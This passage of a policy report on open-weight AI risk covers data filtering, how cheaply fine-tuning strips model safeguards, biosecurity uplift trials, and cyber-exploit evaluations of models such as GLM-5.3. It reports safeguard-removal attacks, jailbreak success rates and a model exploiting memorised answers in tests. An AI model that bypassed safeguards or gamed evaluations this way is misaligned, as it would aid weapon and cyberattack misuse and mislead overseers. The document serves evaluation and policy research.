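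Filtering also doesn't work against every kind of misuse. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results differ because being abusive takes no special knowledge, whereas a biological weapon requires precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. By the same logic, filtering should do little against fraud, since a model that can write a polite email from a bank can also write a fake one. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and it is not yet clear whether filtering can separate the two. Filtering, the best available defence, therefore suits some of the rare, severe risks much better than the common ones.

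### What it costs to undo filtering

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a complete fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps from the *Deep Ignorance* experiment costs only about $50.

O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated the point and argued that the main obstacle might be getting the text. The documents they used for the attack came from a project that cost more than $200,000, a figure that includes the exam. They suggest that collecting good material on a hazardous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, and that genuinely dangerous material might be harder still to collect. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. Neither group knows how good the text has to be, and the value of filtering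 depends heavily on that.

Maiwald and colleagues also experimented with protein models, where an attacker may not face this obstacle. These models learn patterns in protein sequences much as language models learn patterns in text, and developers usually release them with open weights. The team trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data that left out viral proteins. This filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost ability, at a cost of no more than about $80 even for the largest model. Developers of biological models, including Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have relied on this kind of filtering.

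Two other teams have looked for stronger versions of data filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Their largest filtered models performed on medicine as if they had been trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This result doesn't measure how hard it would be to teach the models medicine later.

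In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and then, at regular intervals during pretraining, used some of the removed documents to train models of several sizes to predict medical text badly. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Defence | Text needed to undo it, 113 million weights | Text needed to undo it, 1.03 billion weights |
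| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million word fragments | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual word fragments | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, plus suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the largest model about twenty times harder to retrain than filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. Adding unlearning at the end made almost no difference. Retraining the model still took only 2.09 million word fragments, about as much text as twenty novels, so the gain is less impressive in absolute terms.

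The table also looks hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million word fragments. In the table, one filtered model caught up after 100,000. Much of the gap probably comes from how recovery was measured. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, long before it has learned enough facts to pass an exam. The models, filters and subject areas also differed. Reporting how many training steps or how much text a safeguard withstands means little without specifying what the attacker was trying to recover.

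### Why defences look stronger in their authors' tests

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps. A survey by Casper and colleagues, which first appeared in September 2025, found that the best safeguards added after pretraining held for only several hundred steps when outsiders attacked them.

A defence can pass its developers' tests and still fail against outsiders without anyone having cheated. Developers choose which attacks to run, and they often choose ones similar to those they trained the model to resist. An outsider can try anything and needs only one attack to work. A defence that survives an attack may also fail when the attack's settings change slightly. Hossain and colleagues compared the original tests of four well-known defences and found that they shared no standard set of measurements,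 so the published results cannot be ranked.

Hossain and colleagues also showed that a defence that works against a weak attack can fail against a stronger one. They tuned Booster, a defence designed with weaker attacks in mind, against an attack in which training was short and only 2% of the examples were harmful. On one model, this lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of the defences they tuned.

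*Deep Ignorance* deserves some of the same caution. O'Brien and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks, and they say other attacks could probably extract more. Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering, because they studied refusals. The case for filtering is still stronger than for the other defences, since separate teams have found that it limits what models learn. But no outside team has yet tested a filtered language model of frontier size by attacking it.

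### Why UK AISI favours filtering and full-access audits

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, written after the summer of 2025, rates measures that developers could take, from safeguards inside the model to not releasing the weights. The ratings are the best guesses of the institute's safeguards researchers, who name training data curation (mostly filtering) and full-access audits as two of the most important measures.

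Filtering reduces the danger in the weights, and an audit measures how much is left. An auditor who can only query the model learns how it behaves with its safeguards in place, which, as the safety gap shows, may not predict how it behaves once they are removed. An auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and see what it can then do. Filtering and audits both happen before release, when the developer can still withhold the model. The institute helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, so it is partly rating its own work, but its reasoning about audits does not depend on that experiment.

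Few developers report testing deliberately altered versions of their models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Developers of six mentioned some form of safety-related data curation, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately altered version, for gpt-oss. Developers may have done more than they documented, but a government that wanted to know what altered versions of the other nine could do would have had to find out for itself.

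### What laboratory removal cannot show

These experiments show that an attacker can make an open-weight model cooperate at little cost, but not that its answers would be of much use. The judge in Hossain and colleagues' tests rewards answers that are specific and convincing, but a convincing answer about a pathogen can be wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues explain that a proper test would compare the model's answers to realistic dangerous questions with answers written by experts. They knew of no collection of such questions and expert answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous.

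Even a correct answer from an altered model may add little to what an attacker could already do, and experiments on removing safeguards provide almost none of the numbers needed to calculate added harm. They also don't show whether, or how often, criminals use altered models.

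## Tests of help with biological and chemical weapons

A large biological or chemical attack is the standard example of an unlikely but very severe misuse. Past cases are too few to show AI's effect, so researchers test whether models help with the work an attacker would have to do. Models do very well on written tests, and people do much better on such tests when they use a model. But the largest laboratory trial found no clear effect from using a model on whether beginners could finish the practical work. Most of this research concerns biological rather than chemical weapons.

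### What each kind of test measures

A question benchmark tests AI models on a set of questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Benchmarks are good for comparing models because they are cheap to run and every model can answer the same questions. They are weaker evidence of how much a model would help a person. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that everyday laboratory work also involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which existing benchmarks may miss. A low score is stronger evidence that a model offers little help than a high score is that it offers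 a lot, provided the testers first removed the model's refusals and got its best performance.

In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer imitates an attacker before release by removing the model's refusals, training it further on the dangerous subject and giving it the exam again. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends this kind of check before any release. The check gives a rough idea of how dangerous an altered variant could become, but the result is still an exam score, and an attacker with better data or newer methods may later make the model more dangerous than the test suggested.

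In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign some participants to use a model and others to use only the internet, and set both groups the same task. If one group does clearly better, the model is the likely reason. Uplift trials come closer than any other test to measuring the success rates in the formula for added harm. But they are slow and expensive, most have been small, and the models are usually out of date by the time the results appear. Participants also have to work with harmless substitutes.

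### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. OpenAI's researchers thought this test was inadequate, because a determined attacker would modify the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they therefore trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the results.

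The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. One altered version of the model refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities. The researchers gave another version further training in biology and web searching. OpenAI did not release either version.

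The researchers compared the biology version with the closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, because attackers might trick the public version into helping. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in biology. It uses that label for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise.

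On OpenAI's four in-house benchmarks, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on unwritten laboratory know-how and scored lower on the other three. On written questions about the stages of an attack, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. On four other benchmarks from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web access.

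The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though mostly by a little. It was level with Kimi K2 on laboratory know-how and within the margin of error of all three rival models on the attack questions. It was clearly ahead of all three only on troubleshooting real laboratory procedures, where the unaltered version also clearly beat them.

OpenAI used these results to answer two questions it had set before release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High capability, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most of the benchmarks, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of dangerous capability,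 and OpenAI says the findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

The study improved on counting refusals, but the release decision depended heavily on where OpenAI set the threshold for High. OpenAI placed o3 below High, although the model had outperformed 94% of virology experts. Someone who gave more weight to that result could have set a lower threshold and decided against release. All eight benchmarks were about biology, although the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion also covered chemical risks.

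The measurements could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so it probably understated what attackers could do with the rival models and overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead. But the researchers conceded that more data and better tools might have raised their model's scores. They also warned that a series of releases could reach High capability without any one of them being a big step, and thought it possible that even small open-weight models would reach it if progress continued at a similar pace.

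### How quickly the comparison went out of date

Less than a year later, gpt-oss was no longer close to the best open-weight models. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released that June, and that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

OpenAI treated its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. An open-weight model that matches a closed model from December 2025 may well be above the High threshold, which gpt-oss stayed below. CAISI's overall rating doesn't prove this, because it comes from tests of software, hacking, mathematics and general science, with no separate test of help with weapons.

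A small comparison from September 2026 suggests the same. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded several models' answers to a legitimate research question about a laboratory technique. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85%, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and the newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. Kimi K3's score fell to 75% at a lower effort setting. The comparison is anecdotal because it used one question and one grader, but the result would be surprising if open-weight models were still far behind in biology.

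Developers now cite gpt-oss to justify releasing their own models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a coding model from Meta that scored at or below the level of gpt-oss-120b and two other open-weight models on biological and chemical tests. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's first open-weight model with a dozen others, including gpt-oss-120b, and judges its effect in biology to be limited. Both conclusions may be right, but OpenAI had justified releasing gpt-oss in a similar way, arguing that it was safe partly because other open-weight models were nearly as capable. Judging each new model against those already released, a post-AI baseline, lets risk build up over successive releases.

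### How readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive questions

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than the US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Publicly known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI safety evaluations like scientific papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. CAISI says the benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a long, confident and entirely wrong answer would count as full compliance. The result supports the claim that GLM-5.2 is more willing than the US models to discuss such subjects, but doesn't show that it is better at helping anyone build a weapon.

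CAISI also tested the closed US models with their filters switched on, as they are for the public, but ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights with only its trained refusals. This fairly reflects what users face, but some of the gap may come from the filters rather than from how well each company trained its model to refuse.

CAISI describes its results as a lower bound because it left GLM-5.2's refusals in place. The model refused more often than its Chinese rivals, but this matters mainly for people who use the original model rather than downloading an altered variant.

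### Trials with novices

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The participants worked with harmless materials and without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the companies' safety filters.

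The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Hardly anyone managed it in either group.

| | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

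*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey that produced the forecasts, which covered 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents and the trial's designers all expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and both groups overestimated how many people would succeed without it.

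The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to estimate AI's effect on the main outcome precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter as many successes with AI to 2.6 times as many. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They saw hints of a benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and put the probability of any benefit at 86%.

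The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI doesn't help, although some people cite it as proof. The hypothetical attack described earlier had an annual probability of 0.10% and a cost of $1 trillion. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely and changed nothing else, the expected harm would rise by $400 million a year. At the ends of the interval, it would fall by $260 million or rise by $1.6 billion. A finding of "no significant difference" can thus be consistent with effects that matter a great deal. But the estimate concerns separate laboratory tasks, and nobody knows how much of it would carry over to an attack. It also compares AI with no AI, so it doesn't measure what open weights add when closed models already exist.

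The effect is much larger on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

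This study was smaller and only partly randomised. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, and the researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to one or the other. Two findings are particularly relevant to open weights. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full ability. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. If closed models' safeguards were that easy to get around in 2025, open-weight models of the same ability would have given novices less extra help than a comparison of refusal rates suggests.

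In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a second look at the laboratory trial. They examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them finished, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%.

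The models in the trial often gave bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Their 41% figure is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, their analysis gives less reason to treat the original result as a lasting limit. Anyone can also now download AI of the level tested in the trial, because GLM-5.2 is comparable to a closed model newer than any the trial used.

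### Open-weight models built for biology

Some open-weight models work with proteins or DNA, and scientists use them to predict a protein's structure or design a new one. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a leading example, RFdiffusion3. The University of Washington released it as open-source software in December 2025, and it runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. Refusal training offers little protection here because these models usually don't hold conversations, so developers have relied on filtering the training data, which is easy to undo. Other developers withhold parts of a model or its documentation. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) examines whether general-purpose AI can reconstruct such tools from public information. If it can, withholding them will offer less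 protection. For now, these models are probably most useful to trained scientists, since their designs still have to work in a laboratory, and trials with novices are weak evidence about that risk.

### Is knowledge or practical work the main barrier?

The argument that knowledge is the barrier rests on how few people have it. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* estimates that a few hundred virologists have trained at top programmes, and none of them has wanted to cause a pandemic. If AI gave hundreds of millions of people the same skills, some might want to. The essay therefore recommends filtering dangerous subjects by default and giving access to people with a genuine need. Developers cannot enforce either measure once a model's weights are public, so anyone who accepts the argument has a strong reason to oppose releasing the weights of models with expert-level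 virology skills.

The opposing view is that reading about a procedure is very different from carrying it out. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who ran a pilot with employees new to laboratory work, argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge. NTI also considers the gap between what AI can compute and what someone can do in a laboratory a significant constraint. On this view, an open-weight model that answers every question helps an attacker fairly little, and governments would do better to control materials and equipment. The laboratory trial can't be used to judge how much materials matter, because its researchers supplied them along with a fully equipped laboratory.

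Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that tacit knowledge, or practical skill, is a weaker barrier than it sounds because the term covers very different abilities. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks. Working out why an unfamiliar experiment has failed takes years of experience, but they think the simplest route to causing harm requires only the basics. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. Yet about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, so weeks of practice were not enough for most people with the guidance they had.

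Newer models may provide better guidance, so the need for practical skill is a poor reason to be relaxed about a permanent release. This barrier may also weaken if models can do more of the work themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's newest closed model can carry out on its own. Open-weight models may acquire similar abilities later.

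The answer also depends on the attacker. A trained biologist with a laboratory already has the practical skills but may lack specialist advice. The trial excluded such people, but Gounder (2026) recounts in *Anthropic report* that the five worrying uses of Claude that Anthropic reported in September 2026 all involved scientists. A model could therefore add risk by helping a few experts, even if it is nearly useless to most novices.

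In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If the developer of an open-weight model gets equally inconclusive results, it has to limit what the model learns before release, withhold the weights, or accept a risk that it can't later reduce.

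## Tests of cyberattack capability

Researchers can measure a model's hacking ability more directly than its ability to help with biological weapons. Tests of biological misuse rely on harmless substitutes, but a model can attack real software on an isolated machine, and a program can check whether the attack worked. In mid-2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones on these tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released that August, can build working exploits for browser software by itself, and its safeguards did little to stop testers from using it that way.

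### Puzzles, exploits and simulated networks

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against confusing finding flaws with writing exploits, because a model can be much better at one than the other. Breaking into a whole organisation also takes persistence, since the attacker has to move from one computer to the next over dozens of steps.

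The simplest tests are short skill tasks, often "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must retrieve a piece of text hidden in a deliberately flawed system. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest call for more than ten years' experience. The tasks cover several skills but test them separately, whereas a real attack combines them.

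CyberGym, a benchmark that developers often cite, gives a model descriptions of 1,507 known software flaws and asks it to make the program crash in each case. Each description already gives much of the answer, although news reports tend to present the benchmark as a test of finding flaws. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached the maximum score, so small differences at the top mean little. A crash also doesn't always reveal a new flaw. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), CyberGym's creators reported 759 crashes, but human review confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws among them.

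Benchmarks that require models to build exploits are harder. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, the model gets a flawed version of V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and the patch that later fixed the flaw. It then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. For each of the benchmark's 41 flaws, a program checks which of 16 capabilities the exploit achieves, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes (arbitrary code execution). ExploitGym, which several universities built, uses 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that ExploitBench gives partial credit, whereas an attempt at ExploitGym counts only if the exploit is complete.

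Whether a test gives partial credit can greatly change a model's score. A model that gets halfway through every task scores 50% with partial credit and zero if only complete exploits count. One that finishes half the tasks and makes no progress on the rest scores 50% under either method, and is far more useful to an attacker. Scores also depend on the number of tries. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each try has a 49% chance of solving it at least once in three tries, so a tester who reports the best of three will publish a much higher figure than one who allows a single try.

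Evaluators use simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a long attack. UK AISI's "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model works alone and gets as far as it can within a limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments).

These networks leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. They have no defenders or defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The designers also built in a path to the target, and the attack starts with the intruder already inside the network. A model that completes The Last Ones can therefore attack a small, badly defended company, but it might not get far against a bank with a security team. However, the tests don't allow a human to step in where the model gets stuck, as an attacker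 could in a real attack.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first public estimate of how long open-weight models take to match the hacking capabilities of closed models. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered most likely to be the leading open-weight models when they were released. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

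On the cyberattack test The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, UK AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. This price advantage matters less because DeepSeek's model did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the leaders. But on short tasks that DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.5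 both always solved, DeepSeek's cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

UK AISI has far fewer networks than short tasks, so it gives the networks less weight. When a model stalls, UK AISI can't tell whether the model lacks a particular hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. It also did little to bring out the open-weight models' full capability, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

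CAISI independently reached a similar result in its July assessment of GLM-5.2, which found the model's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. But a lag measured in months can hide a large gap in ability. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well ahead of all earlier models. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reported an even larger jump on ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview completed 157 exploits for the intended flaws and Opus 4.6 completed only 15. UK AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would soon make the same jump.

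Moonshot began offering Kimi K3, a major open-weight model, through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their test results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, a simulated multi-step cyberattack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the best American models had reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most capable closed models.

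Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on an average of 20. The score includes partial credit, so on its own it made Kimi K3 look much closer to building usable exploits than it was. The institutes called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests.

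Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than the four-month average that Epoch AI has measured for general AI capabilities since January 2026. It overlaps with UK AISI's range, but the two estimates come from different models and methods, so they can't show whether the lag is still shrinking.

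All of these estimates of the lag could be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 general benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers train on material resembling the public tests. It is unclear whether hacking scores have the same problem, but Epoch's index relies heavily on published benchmarks.

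### GLM-5.3, from announcement to outside tests

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately developed this ability by training the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments.

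Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% it gave for Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. On ExploitBench, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, far below Mythos 5's 78.0%, as Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen noted. The ExploitBench comparison is more informative because CyberGym has little room left to distinguish the best models.

Z.ai also presented the model as a tool for defence and said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in real software. According to noze, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 on 18 August but gave details of only 53, so outsiders could check only about 2% of the claim. Withholding details of flaws until they are fixed is normal and sensible. Over half of the total came from one outside firm.

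Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion weights and that the company used the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before they can use their most capable hacking models.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own assessment on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

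In October the security firm Irregular tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents and run in simulated networks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). In those three, it used access to one application to reach internal services, worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

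Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly reported a score for GLM-5.3 that was far too low in the results it published on 30 October. Earlier that month, it had concluded that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, based partly on GLM-5.2's average of 2.80 out of 16 on ExploitBench. The newer GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61. The institute checked the logs and found that the model had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed how the test software handled the model's earlier reasoning and ran both models again. GLM-5.2's average rose to 3.37 and GLM-5.3's to 8.34.

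日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on the evaluation, states that all 41 tasks cost $679, or about $17 each, and took 74 hours to run. The episode is a good reason to distrust low scores. The institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove a model lacks it, particularly when attackers can change the conditions freely.

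### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits if customers and governments regard a cheap open-weight rival as dangerous. It also chose the tests. Testers without that interest counted different things, so their results are not a direct check on Anthropic's.

| Tester | What it counted | GLM-5.3 | Closed model used for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, partial credit | 54% | Mythos 5: 78% |
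| CAISI | ExploitBench, partial credit, best of three tries | about 61% | |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, partial credit, one try | 52% | Opus 4.8: 33% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench tasks reaching the top tier, one try | 8 of 41 | Opus 4.8: 1 of 41 |
| Anthropic | Working browser exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Irregular | Network attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | |

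The 12% success rate in Anthropic's test and the 52% in the Japanese one are compatible, because Anthropic's test counts complete exploits and the Japanese one gives partial credit. Irregular's result for GLM-5.3, three out of 13 scenarios (23%), is also not directly comparable to the 29% that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview on Irregular's benchmark. The 29% is the share of all runs that succeeded, while the 23% is the share of scenarios that GLM-5.3 completed at least once, however many runs it took.

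The two government results support Anthropic on the main point. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the top tier eight times and achieved arbitrary code execution in seven of those cases. Neither GLM-5.2 in that test nor Kimi K3 in July had achieved arbitrary code execution on any task. GLM-5.3 also did much better than Opus 4.8, a model Anthropic sells, although the institute reused its earlier score for Opus 4.8 instead of rerunning the model with the new settings. CAISI's 61% is slightly above the 57% it gave Mythos Preview in July, but the best-of-three method may account for the difference.

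Anthropic's comparison, however, is limited to browser exploits and to Mythos Preview, which dates from April. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos Preview's successor. On Epoch's index, which covers many kinds of hacking, a lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview at building browser exploits but not at hacking in general.

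Even the exploit results may overstate what the model can do. The Japanese institute tested V8 on its own, but a real browser has further protections to stop an attacker who controls V8 from taking over the computer. All the flaws were already public, so the model may have seen analyses or finished exploits during training. Irregular found direct evidence of memorisation in a separate test, in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. The firm had seen closed models use memorised code too.

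Memorisation makes these benchmarks a poor measure of whether a model can find unknown flaws. Memorisation matters less for attacks on computers whose owners haven't installed an available fix, because an exploit works equally well whether the model invented it or remembered it.

### What Z.ai's safeguards amounted to

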